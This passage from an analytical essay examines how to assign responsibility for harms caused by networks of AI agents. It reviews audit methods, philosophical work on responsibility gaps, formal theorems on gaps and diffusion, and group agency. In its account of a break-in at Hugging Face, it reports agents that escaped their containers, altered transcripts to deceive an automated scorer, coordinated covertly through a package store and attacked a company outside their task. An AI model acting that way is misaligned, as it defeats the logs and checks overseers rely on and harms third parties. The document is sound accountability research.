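Du and Chen's guarantees depend on three assumptions, and each has failed in an incident this year. One assumption is that investigators can rerun every component exactly. But commercial models hosted on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input, so a replay may give only a statistical estimate. In the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model at all.

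Audita also assumes that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, but OpenAI's agents communicated through a package store that nobody had intended for messages. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not wrongly blame any agent.

The remaining assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. If the credentials Moltbook exposed had been signing keys, a forged message would have looked genuine.

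Du and Chen prove that, even if all three assumptions hold, no standard that judges conduct only from the record can both clear every rule-following agent and catch every wrong output that caused harm. This is because agents can follow every rule and still make honest mistakes. To catch all the harmful mistakes, an auditor would have to know the right answer to the task itself. For example, if a medical agent follows its procedure but recommends the wrong drug, an auditor may be able to tell from the log that it broke no rule, but would need medical knowledge to tell that the recommendation was wrong.

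An attacker can also make an innocent agent a real cause of harm. Suppose a malicious agent does harm only when it receives a routine message from a particular colleague. Without that message the harm would not have happened, so the colleague's degree of responsibility is 1. Du and Chen staged such attacks in 600 incidents. Audita recorded the innocent agent's causal role each time but never found that agent culpable, and it identified the attacker. This is the main practical benefit of separating causation from breach.

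The method also takes a lot of computing time, which doubles with each extra suspect. Analysing about eight suspects takes one second. If that rate continued, 30 suspects would take around seven weeks, and analysing the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack would be impossible in practice. Investigators would have to group similar agents or narrow the list in some other way. Audita has so far been tested only in simulations, and it does not cover harm that builds up gradually without a clear moment at which it occurs.

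### The Hugging Face records

The inquiry into the break-in had unusually rich evidence, but some of the agents had tampered with it. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Agents had broken out of their containers, the sealed environments they worked in, and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so a transcript could show a different command from the one the agent actually ran.

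In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments like this one, and the steps an agent took to set up the deception remained visible in its transcript. But the technique was meant to be hard to detect, and the investigators admit they could have missed subtler uses. At least 20% of the agents expressed an interest in tampering. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and made little effort to hide their reasoning. Agents that wanted to mislead human investigators might be more careful.

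There were also unintentional gaps in the records. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset, and individual actions had no timestamps until the investigators reconstructed them. To check how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of those agents' transcripts were missing. The gaps are therefore unlikely to change the overall account, but they could matter a great deal to anyone trying to blame a particular agent.

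A more serious concern is that AI agents did most of the reading of the evidence, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any lies but could not rule them out. The investigators made spot checks by hand, and much of the basic account, such as who posted the stolen credentials, is based on messages that others could check. Their descriptions of what agents intended depend more heavily on the model's reading.

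A model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, although it could have made similar errors. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. Investigators could then test an explanation without trusting any model's account of it.

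### Identifiers, logs and signed delegation

Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail from its own records, which showed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but it could not immediately tell who was behind it. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

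An agent identifier is meant to link an agent to the party behind it in a way that others can verify. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that regulators should require such identifiers, along with a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Without identifiers and logs, someone harmed by a delegation chain that runs through three companies may be unable to show which companies contributed.

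The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority in February 2026, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published a common format for recording what agents do. Srinivasan thinks the missing piece is a legal requirement to use such tools. Her proposal links an agent to its developer, but a victim may have more reason to look for the deployer. On Moltbook, for example, knowing which company's model an agent ran on would reveal little about who had told it to promote a cryptocurrency.

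Signed delegation adds a record of who authorized each agent and for what. A company might sign a statement that its purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000 before Friday. If that agent passes part of the job to another, it signs a narrower permission, perhaps for $5,000, and the seller can check the whole chain before accepting an order. This would make it much easier to establish who had allowed a purchase. But a signature shows only that the permission was genuine when it was issued, so the seller still has to check whether it has changed since.

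The agents in the break-in developed a basic version themselves. On 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, fewer than 1% of the messages on the board. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name, but nothing connected that name to anyone outside the board. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

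None of these tools would record everything that matters. On Moltbook, a valid signature could show which account a post came from but not whether the account's owner had dictated the text. Pricing agents can influence each other through public prices without sending a message that anyone could sign. Someone who intends harm can run an agent with no identifier, so identifiers work only if websites and other companies refuse to deal with agents that lack them, which would also shut out some harmless users.

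Tracing agents also reduces people's privacy. An agent that disputes a bill or books a medical appointment may pass on addresses, symptoms or bank details, and a log of every handoff would put copies of them in several companies' files. A permanent identifier would let those companies recognise the same person's agent across many sites. One compromise is to give each agent a pseudonym that only a registrar can link to its owner, and only after a court order or a serious incident. But the registrar's database would be an attractive target for thieves, and people would have to trust whoever runs it.

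Companies could also share only a digital fingerprint of each message and keep the text private. The fingerprint would later show whether anyone had changed the text, but only if the company had kept it. The hospital would need very little of this information. The carrier could give the hospital the size and time of each request and the rule its own agent applied, without revealing what the shops were sending or to whom.

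## When no one knew enough or controlled enough

Even if full records from the carrier show the hospital every cause of its missing delivery that morning, the hospital may still find nobody to blame, because no shop knew what the others wanted and no person at the carrier was watching the total. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether such cases leave a real gap, and a 2026 paper offers a mathematical proof that they sometimes must.

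### Excuses among many hands

The problem of many hands got its name from the study of government. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, noted that people usually respond to it by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole institution. He thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person did and whether their excuse was valid.

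*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses an official's excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. When four shops request space, each can truthfully say that the carrier's agent would have dropped the hospital's delivery even if that shop had not made its request. But if this excuses one shop, it excuses all four, and nobody is responsible for something they did together.

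Ignorance also does not always excuse people. Thompson argues that an oil company executive can be at fault without predicting which safety step a drilling team will skip, if the executive should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because the team had strong incentives to finish quickly. By this standard, OpenAI could be at fault without having foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, if the June incident made further harmful misuse of the package store likely.

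Thompson concedes that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can still far exceed the combined faults of everyone involved. But this does not obviously leave any responsibility unassigned, because blame does not have to match the harm in size. Someone who drops a cigarette in dry grass commits a small fault, even if the fire destroys a village.

His remedy is to make named people responsible for the design of the organisation. These overseers would watch for faults in its structure and recommend changes, and if they neglected this job, everyone would know whom to blame for the next disaster. They would have to be independent and also know the organisation well, which can conflict, because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. The remedy involves even more people, but gives them clearer duties. The owner of a single-owner network could already appoint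 such an overseer, but it is unclear who could do so in a network with several owners.

Investigators can fully explain what caused a failure without judging the people involved. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, but deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. More evidence would not close this kind of accountability gap, because it comes from a decision not to judge.

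In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how computing makes the problem worse. Besides many hands, she identified three barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. People could change these attitudes and business practices. Nissenbaum argued that accountability was eroding, not that no one could be held accountable.

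### Machines that their makers cannot predict

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argued that learning machines create a deeper problem. Traditionally, the user is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Through the operating manual, the manufacturer transfers control of the machine to the user, along with responsibility for what it does.

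No manual can fully describe a machine that changes its behaviour in use. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Because the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory, the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, and Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. The wait was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

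An obvious objection is that the manufacturer knew some lifts would sometimes behave badly, even if it could not predict which or when. Matthias replies in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This is the weakest point in his argument, because a manufacturer that knows the failure rate can decide whether the lift is good enough to sell, warn its customers, or add a button that overrides the learning. Thompson's standard requires only this general foresight. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might have to answer for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. His gap is therefore limited to responsibility for the particular event, when the decision to use the machine was reasonable.

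His argument also needs some adjustment for today's agents. He was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, whereas a language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after training. But he also observed that as programmers lose control over a machine, its environment gains influence over it. In a network, that environment includes other agents, whose messages can change an agent's behaviour without retraining.

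Matthias's gap is about blame, so it matches the culpability gap, one of four that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. The other three can have different causes. An engineer who cannot explain an agent's decision, even to herself, faces a gap in moral accountability. A public agency that uses a supplier's trade secrets to avoid scrutiny creates a gap in public accountability. If nobody has told a deployer's staff what they are supposed to prevent, the gap is in active responsibility. These three gaps can arise even with software that never learns, and better documentation, disclosure rules or training might close them.

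### Denying the gap, or filling it

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Peter Königs questions whether they are a real problem. *The Accountability Horizon* associates his view with the idea that existing institutions can absorb any leftover responsibility. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap and proposes a forward-looking responsibility for putting things right.

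These replies are convincing about compensation. Matthias himself notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault, through insurance and taxes. His example is a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars with a twenty-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and nobody finds this troubling. That is harder to say when the loss falls on a hospital that never agreed to take the risk. Insurance would replace the money, but the hospital still would not know whether anyone had wronged it.

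Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, has proposed a way to assign responsibility for harms that arise from many small, morally neutral actions. By default, he would assign full responsibility to everyone in the network whose action contributed, whatever they intended, and then let individual parties show why they should be exempt. He adapts the idea from strict liability, under which a party can owe compensation without fault. The proposal also depends on everyone knowing the rule in advance, so that they have a reason to keep one another from causing harm.

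In the hospital's case, each shop and the carrier would begin with full responsibility for the missing supplies. That might encourage the shops to demand that the carrier publish its total bookings. But the incentive works only if the parties can influence one another. The owner of a Moltbook agent could do little about thousands of strangers, and full responsibility for whatever the site produced would mainly give that owner a reason to leave. Calling this moral responsibility is also contentious. A shop that innocently asked for 3 pallets may owe the hospital something but does not seem to deserve the same resentment as a shop that knew what would happen.

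### When is there really no one?

Before deciding how to fill a gap, it helps to know when one exists. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought other philosophers had been "too quick" to conclude that nobody is responsible for some joint outcomes. They developed this view in a later paper. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if three things are true:

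- The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- Their action was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
- They had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause.

A "responsibility void" is an outcome for which nobody meets all three conditions for responsibility. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Both helped cause the failure, but neither had an option less likely to fail, so neither is responsible for it.

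Each shop, by contrast, could have avoided contributing to the problem by asking for ordinary space. A shop that thought others might also be making priority requests, and knew what could follow, meets the conditions even though it could not have saved the delivery alone. But suppose every shop had good reason to believe that nobody else used the priority service. As far as each could tell, its request carried no risk, so it had no safer alternative. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void, which results from justified but false beliefs. They thought such voids were rare in committees, but were less confident about other settings. Agents from different companies often cannot see one another's actions, so false but reasonable beliefs may be more common among them and their owners.

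Another kind of void depends on what people may reasonably do. Suppose three managers must decide whether to release an agent, which has to be accurate, secure and lawful. Each manager thinks it fails on one point, a different one in each case. If they vote on the three points separately, each point passes two to one, and the company releases an agent that all three managers think it should hold back. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that nobody need be responsible for the result in such cases, since everyone voted honestly. Braham and van Hees reply that a manager could have stopped the release by voting against the other points. Whether there is a void then depends on whether it is acceptable to vote against one's real opinion, which cannot be determined from a log.

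Braham and van Hees's main result is a theorem about rules for making joint decisions. A rule is complete if it never produces a responsibility void, and uniform if everyone who is responsible for anything about the outcome is responsible for exactly the same things. They prove that only a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome whatever the others do, can be both complete and uniform.

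People who contribute to the same outcome can be responsible for different features of it. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair's vote decides for Ben. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. Ben and Charlie are men. A member who voted for Alice helped to bring about the hiring of a social choice theorist but did all they could to avoid hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a social choice theorist.

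The theorem shows only that every non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible outcomes can lead to a void or to divided responsibility in some situation, not that it always will. It also treats any difference between outcomes, even a trivial one, as something people might be responsible for. Still, it suggests that multi-owner networks, which normally have no dictator, should aim for divided responsibility rather than a void. The hospital can ask the carrier about its rule and the shops about their requests, without expecting all of them to answer for the same thing. Braham and van Hees also prefer divided responsibility to a void, though they admit that people can argue over whose part was worse.

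### Gap and diffusion as formal properties

A company designing a network might want to know in advance whether it could leave a gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, provide definitions that a computer can check. The parties, human or artificial, act once each in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. Party i is responsible for a harm if the harm happened and

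∃ aᵢ ∀ aᵢ₊₁ … ∀ aₙ : no harm,

with the earlier actions a₁ to aᵢ₋₁ left as they were. In words, given what had already happened, party i had some action that would have prevented the harm whatever everyone after it did. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no party is responsible in this sense. Diffusion is a harm for which more than one is. Diffusion can be a problem too, because each party may leave it to the others to act, or blame them afterwards.

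The first two cases in the table are from Jiang and Naumov. The other three apply their definition to the hospital, assuming that each shop asks for either 3 pallets or none and that the carrier's agent follows a fixed rule.

| Case | Who could have guaranteed that there was no harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do | Both factories | Diffusion |
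| A prisoner needs support from a clemency board and then the governor, and the board refuses | Neither | Gap |
| Three shops each ask for 3 pallets | All three shops | Diffusion |
| Four shops each ask for 3 pallets | None of the shops | Gap |
| Four shops, with a dispatcher who can overrule the agent at the end | The dispatcher | Neither |

The order in which parties act can affect who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team, Ann, Bob and Charles, that must send a woman and a man in matching costumes to an opening ceremony. If all three choose at the same time and pick different colours, there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, either man could match her, so responsibility is diffused between them. If she chooses last, she alone can guarantee a match. The order makes no difference in the clemency case, because each side can block a pardon and neither can grant one alone.

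These results depend on requiring a "guarantee", which is a demanding standard. Under Braham and van Hees's weaker condition, the clemency board would be responsible if it thought the governor might have agreed with it, because supporting the prisoner would have made its own contribution to the execution less likely. The four shops could also be responsible. A company that says there is a responsibility gap should therefore have to say which standard it is using.

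The definition also leaves out time and attention. Adding a dispatcher closes the gap under the definition, but a dispatcher with three seconds to check each lorry would only be a moral crumple zone, there to take the blame. The formal test can show where a network needs someone with the power to stop a harm, but not whether that person has a fair chance to use it.

Checking a large network is difficult. A table of every combination of actions makes the check easy, but with 30 agents and two possible actions each, the table would have more than a billion rows. A formula can describe the same network much more briefly. Jiang and Naumov show how hard the check then becomes in the worst case:

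- **No diffusion:** this check is Π₂-complete. Π₂ covers questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that…?"
- **No gap:** this is Π₃-complete, which adds another layer: "for every X, is there a Y such that, for every Z…?" For every harmful course of events, some party must have had an action that would have worked against every later response.
- **Neither gap nor diffusion:** this is only Π₂-complete, although it appears to ask for more.

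"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class, and computer scientists believe that none of these problems has an efficient general solution. The last result is surprising, but it has an intuitive explanation. If one party can guarantee safety and no later party is allowed to share the responsibility, the outcome must be settled as soon as the first party has acted. Otherwise, someone later could still have prevented the harm. The check therefore doesn't have to consider every later response separately, which removes a layer. Real networks may be easier than the worst case. For example, the carrier's rule depends only on a total, so anyone can work it out by hand.

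### The accountability horizon

Jiang and Naumov show that only some networks leave gaps. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga go further and argue that no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be acceptable once AI agents are autonomous enough. Their result concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and at least one AI agent. In a hospital, for example, a loop of three members might include a diagnostic agent that informs a treatment agent, which advises a doctor, whose notes then go back to the diagnostic agent.

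They require any division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability.** A party can have a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability bound.** A party's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one party's share must reach some minimum, so that the framework does not divide responsibility into negligible pieces.
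4. **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that always acts outside what the supervisor would approve and whose beliefs are 80% independent has an autonomy of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The theorem uses the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, written Λ.

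The proof has four steps. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else can have a share. A lemma then states that no member's foresight of such an outcome can exceed 1 − Λ, because each member's predictions depend on an agent whose choices are partly hidden from the others. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ either. With |C| members in the loop, the shares therefore add up to at most |C| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

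Λ > 1 − 1/|C|.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon. For a loop of three, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If autonomy is 0.8, each member's share can be at most 0.2. The three shares then total at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 unassigned.

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Largest possible total at autonomy 0.8 | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
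| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0 |

In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example of the diagnostic loop, autonomy is 0.175, far below the threshold. A network of trading agents comes close, at 0.621. These figures are invented for illustration. They also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated networks, all of which behaved as predicted, but Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is internally consistent.

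They conclude that above the threshold, better audits or more transparency can help only if they reduce the agents' autonomy. This would be important for anyone deploying agents if it were right, but each part of the argument has problems.

### Does responsibility add up to one?

Compensation from several parties adds up. If the hospital lost £10,000 and three parties each pay it £2,000, it is still £4,000 short. Blame does not obviously add up in the same way. If two people together push a stranger's car off a cliff, the other's help does not make either of them only half to blame. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility also need not add up to 1.

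Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by pointing to joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of several parties. But if each party is liable for the whole loss, the shares would add up to more than 1, even though the victim collects only once. They also show that requiring a smaller total only moves the threshold. If 0.6 of the responsibility is enough, a loop of three can have autonomy of up to 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. This does not help their defense if blame has no fixed total.

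The unassigned 0.4 is not a responsibility void in Braham and van Hees's sense either. To rule out a void, they require only that somebody be responsible for each feature of the outcome, and three parties are responsible here.

Foresight is an even more doubtful cap. Under strict liability, a party can owe the full loss without having foreseen anything. The cap also fails for ordinary blame. Suppose a drunk driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. Under the axiom, the driver's share of responsibility could be at most 0.001, yet most people would call the driver reckless for taking the risk at all and blame them heavily. The axiom also rewards ignorance, because a deployer that never tests its agents together has less foresight than one that does, and so has a smaller maximum share.

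The two axioms seem plausible only when "responsibility" means something different in each. One axiom assumes a fixed total of responsibility, which fits compensation, although compensation is often owed regardless of what anyone could foresee. The other requires some link to foresight, which fits blame, but blame has no fixed total. If the word means the same thing in both, at least one of the axioms loses its support.

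### Long loops and likely harms

The table also shows that, at autonomy 0.8, a loop of three fails the test but a loop of five passes. A company could therefore pass by adding two reviewers who understand nothing about the agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest avoiding small loops to allow more autonomy, whereas the usual worry about many hands is that involving more people makes responsibility harder to assign.

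The reason is that the theorem adds together the members' foresight, although each member's foresight is a separate estimate of the same event. If five people each think there is a 20% chance of rain, their estimates don't add up to a 100% chance.

The most serious problem is in the lemma. It uses a limit on how much a member's knowledge tells them about this particular outcome to derive a limit on the probability they can assign to it. But a person with no special information can still rightly expect something that usually happens. Suppose the carrier's agent drops a delivery on 19 mornings out of 20. A dispatcher who knows nothing about today's requests can correctly put the chance of a dropped delivery at 0.95. If the agents were fully autonomous, the lemma would limit the dispatcher's foresight to 0.

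The paper's appendix contains the missing piece. At one stage, its formula limits a member's foresight to

base rate + √(information/2),

where the base rate is how often the outcome occurs in general. The base rate then disappears from the conclusion without explanation. If it stays in, the contradiction no longer follows for common outcomes. With a base rate of 0.5 and no special information, three members could each have a share of up to 0.5. That makes 1.5 in total, more than enough.

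The corrected formula leaves a deficit for rare harms. If the base rate is 1% and nobody has special information, three members can together take at most 3% of the responsibility. Autonomy can increase this deficit by hiding the signs that this morning will be unlike the others. But the same arithmetic applies to any rare accident that its participants could not foresee, including accidents that don't involve AI.

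The claim that networks below the threshold are always safe also fails. Low autonomy raises the maximum possible foresight, but it does not guarantee that anyone has that much. If three members each put the chance of harm at 1%, their shares cannot reach 1 however closely they supervise their agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is most of what they needed to prove. They recommend that organisations use the threshold to check their systems, but a company that knows which side of it a system is on may still know little about whether anyone can be held accountable.

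Even passing the test might not help a victim, because the model lets AI agents hold shares. In a loop with one doctor and two agents, if autonomy is 0.5, the doctor's share can be at most 0.5. The agents hold the rest, and they have no money or reputation to lose.

### What survives

The theorem shows that three claims about responsibility cannot all hold when a harm is rare and surprising: that responsibility is a fixed total, that individuals must hold all of it, and that each share depends on how well its holder foresaw the exact outcome. A compensation scheme can drop the link to foresight. Someone making a moral judgement can drop the fixed total and ask whether each party took a reasonable risk. The theorem does not prove that autonomous networks put people beyond accountability. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their result applies only to shares held by individuals, and that it no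 longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the harm.

The case for a gap in blame rests on the possibility that everyone took reasonable care and harm followed anyway, and it does not need the theorem. This possibility covers fewer cases than the situation Matthias described, because failing to predict the particular event is a poor excuse when harm of the same kind was likely. It also covers fewer cases than Jiang and Naumov's definition, because people can be at fault for raising a risk that they could not have eliminated alone.

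The hospital would have nobody to blame only if the shops had sound reasons for thinking that priority space was plentiful, the carrier had tested its rule on busy mornings with medical supplies among the cargo and found nothing wrong, and its dispatchers had no realistic chance to step in. It would then be unfair to blame anyone, but the hospital could still ask the carrier to explain what had happened and to pay for the supplies.

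## Whether the network itself can be held responsible

If the shops, the carrier and its dispatchers all took reasonable care, the hospital has no person to blame, but it might still blame the network. People already blame some collectives this way. A court can fine an oil company for a spill without convicting any employee, and the public can resent the company without knowing who works there. The philosopher Christian List thinks people's long experience with companies could help them decide how to treat AI.

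### Groups as the first artificial agents

A group agent is a collective organised so that it has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview about swarms of AI agents, List says that group agents were arguably the first artificial agents, and names the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest that still exist. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes them as a kind of AI that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. A company, for example, takes in information, processes it and acts on the result, using people and committees where a computer uses circuits. A network of AI agents would combine the two, because its electronic members are organised socially.

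List sets three conditions for being an agent of any kind:

1. **Representation:** it has internal states that encode how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
2. **Motivation:** it has states that encode how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
3. **Action:** it can affect its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

Every pedestrian in a crowd crossing a square meets the conditions for responsibility, but the crowd itself does not, because it has no destination and no shared record of where the exits are. It can still do harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) imagines a freak stampede in which the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. He concludes that nobody is responsible, and that the crowd is too unstructured to be a candidate for responsibility.

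A shared goal does not make a group an agent either. When workers go on strike, List still regards the individual workers as the agents. A firm is different because economists cannot explain what it does without treating the firm itself as having beliefs and goals. List argues that if the best explanation of something's behaviour requires a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real, just as physicists accept gravity because they need it to explain how things move.

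These conditions are easy to meet, and List accepts that even a thermostat can satisfy them. Being an agent in List's sense is therefore weak evidence that a network deserves blame.

### A view that most members reject

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that describing a group's beliefs was only an indirect way of describing its members' beliefs. A puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows why this cannot always be right. Suppose the carrier replaces its scheduling agent with three agents that vote. They should drop the hospital's delivery if and only if the lorry is overbooked and the supplies can wait.

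| | Is the lorry overbooked? | Can the supplies wait? | Drop the delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent, even though each agent's own judgments are consistent. Two of the three agents judge that the lorry is overbooked, and two judge that the supplies can wait. Together, these premises imply dropping the delivery, yet two of the three agents oppose dropping it. If the carrier's software takes a vote on each premise and derives the conclusion, the supplies stay in the warehouse although most of the agents favoured sending them. If it takes a vote only on the conclusion, the supplies go out, but the carrier cannot justify the decision by citing the majority's judgments on the premises.

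The three managers who released an agent that they all thought they should hold back faced a version of this dilemma with three premises. List points to a general result that no democratically organised group can always follow its majority on each of several logically connected questions and remain consistent. A group that wants consistent views must therefore sometimes adopt one that most of its members reject. This means that "the group judged that the delivery should be dropped" is not shorthand for what most of its members judged.

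List also uses the dilemma to argue that a group's responsibility does not always reduce to that of its members. This step is less secure, because somebody at the carrier chose to count votes on the premises, and the hospital would have received its supplies if that person had chosen the other procedure. List accepts that people are responsible for designing an organisation, as well as for authorising or carrying out what it does, but he claims that their combined responsibility may still be less than the harm seems to warrant. However, blame need not match a harm in size, so a shortfall does not by itself prove that the group must bear the rest.

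### When a group is fit to be held responsible

List's main example of a shortfall in responsibility is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Blaming the company itself would have filled that gap.

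List warns against reasoning that the company must be responsible because it would be convenient if it were. A hurricane does not become blameworthy because nobody else is. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit therefore set further conditions that a group has to meet before it is fit to be held responsible. In List's later version, they are:

- **Moral judgement:** it can judge its own options as right or wrong, and those judgements can guide what it does.
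- **Information:** it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it can choose between options, and its own beliefs and goals make the difference, rather than some fluke.

Information and control are also conditions for blaming a person. Dogs fail the condition of moral judgement because they have goals but cannot ask whether those goals are right. A company can meet that condition if, for example, it has a compliance department that can stop an unlawful plan. Pettit calls such a group "conversable", meaning outsiders can challenge it with reasons and expect reasons in reply. One employee with a conscience is not enough if nothing they say can change what the company does.

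List thinks that an AI system could meet these conditions in principle, although in 2021 he saw a large gap between pursuing goals and making moral judgements. Other philosophers doubt that AI needs its own theory of responsibility. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that the responsibility gaps attributed to AI reduce to the problem of many hands, unless people accept that collectives can be responsible agents.

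### A loose forum and an organised attack

List's two sets of conditions give different results for Moltbook and for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

| Condition | Moltbook | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | No: contradictory posts stood side by side, and nothing settled which of them the forum accepted | Partly: agents relied on shared notes and on one another's discoveries |
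| Motivation | No common goal | Mostly: many agents worked on deceiving the scorer |
| Action | Hardly: few joint projects got anywhere | Yes: hundreds of agents attacked one company |
| Moral judgement | Not as a group | Some agents objected, but no procedure made an objection binding |
| Information | No way to pool what agents knew | Yes: agents recognised that the attack was outside their task |
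| Control | Nothing for the group to control | Partly: agents could drop a plan, but none had clear authority to call off the attack |

Moltbook resembles the crowd in the square, but the OpenAI network is harder to classify. Its agents shared a false belief about the scorer, which shaped their work for days. New agents continued projects from the notes of earlier ones, so the work did not depend on any single member. Both facts favour treating the network as a group agent. But nearly every agent in Wijk and colleagues' sample gave the scorer as a reason for joining the attack. If each member had the goal individually, an investigator can explain much of the attack as List explains a strike, without attributing a mind to the group.

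*Distributional AGI Safety* distinguishes AI agents that form a group agent, as people form a corporation, from agents that merely interact, as traders do in a market. One sign of a group agent is a closely connected core that persists as individual agents come and go. OpenAI's agents used their main message board for only about five days, and the share of assignments from their first coordinator fell steadily. At most, they were an early and unstable form of group agent.

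They also fell short on moral judgement. One agent vetoed a deceptive email and another dropped the idea, which is a small example of what Pettit means by conversable. But the agent that called the whole attack malicious changed only its own behaviour. A firm would not count as having a working conscience if one employee refused to join a burglary and the rest carried it out.

When Franklin and Rachman asked List whether incidents like these were early signs of group agency, he called them scary for society and fascinating to study. He then discussed a separate phenomenon, aggregation, in which a group performs better than its members only because someone combines their answers. The political scientist Nicholas Miller used a class's multiple-choice exams to create an imaginary student who gave the most common answer to every question. This student did much better than the average real one.

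Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such people, it is right about 98% of the time. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may gain much less from voting. Miller's example also shows that impressive collective results are weak evidence of group agency, since the imaginary student wanted nothing and could not act.

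### Ships, rivers and ownerless agents

A legal system can treat something as a person without deciding whether it has a mind. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and recombine for a particular purpose. An AI system might be able to make contracts and face sanctions, for example, but have no right to vote. They propose asking which obligations would be useful to assign, instead of what the system really is.

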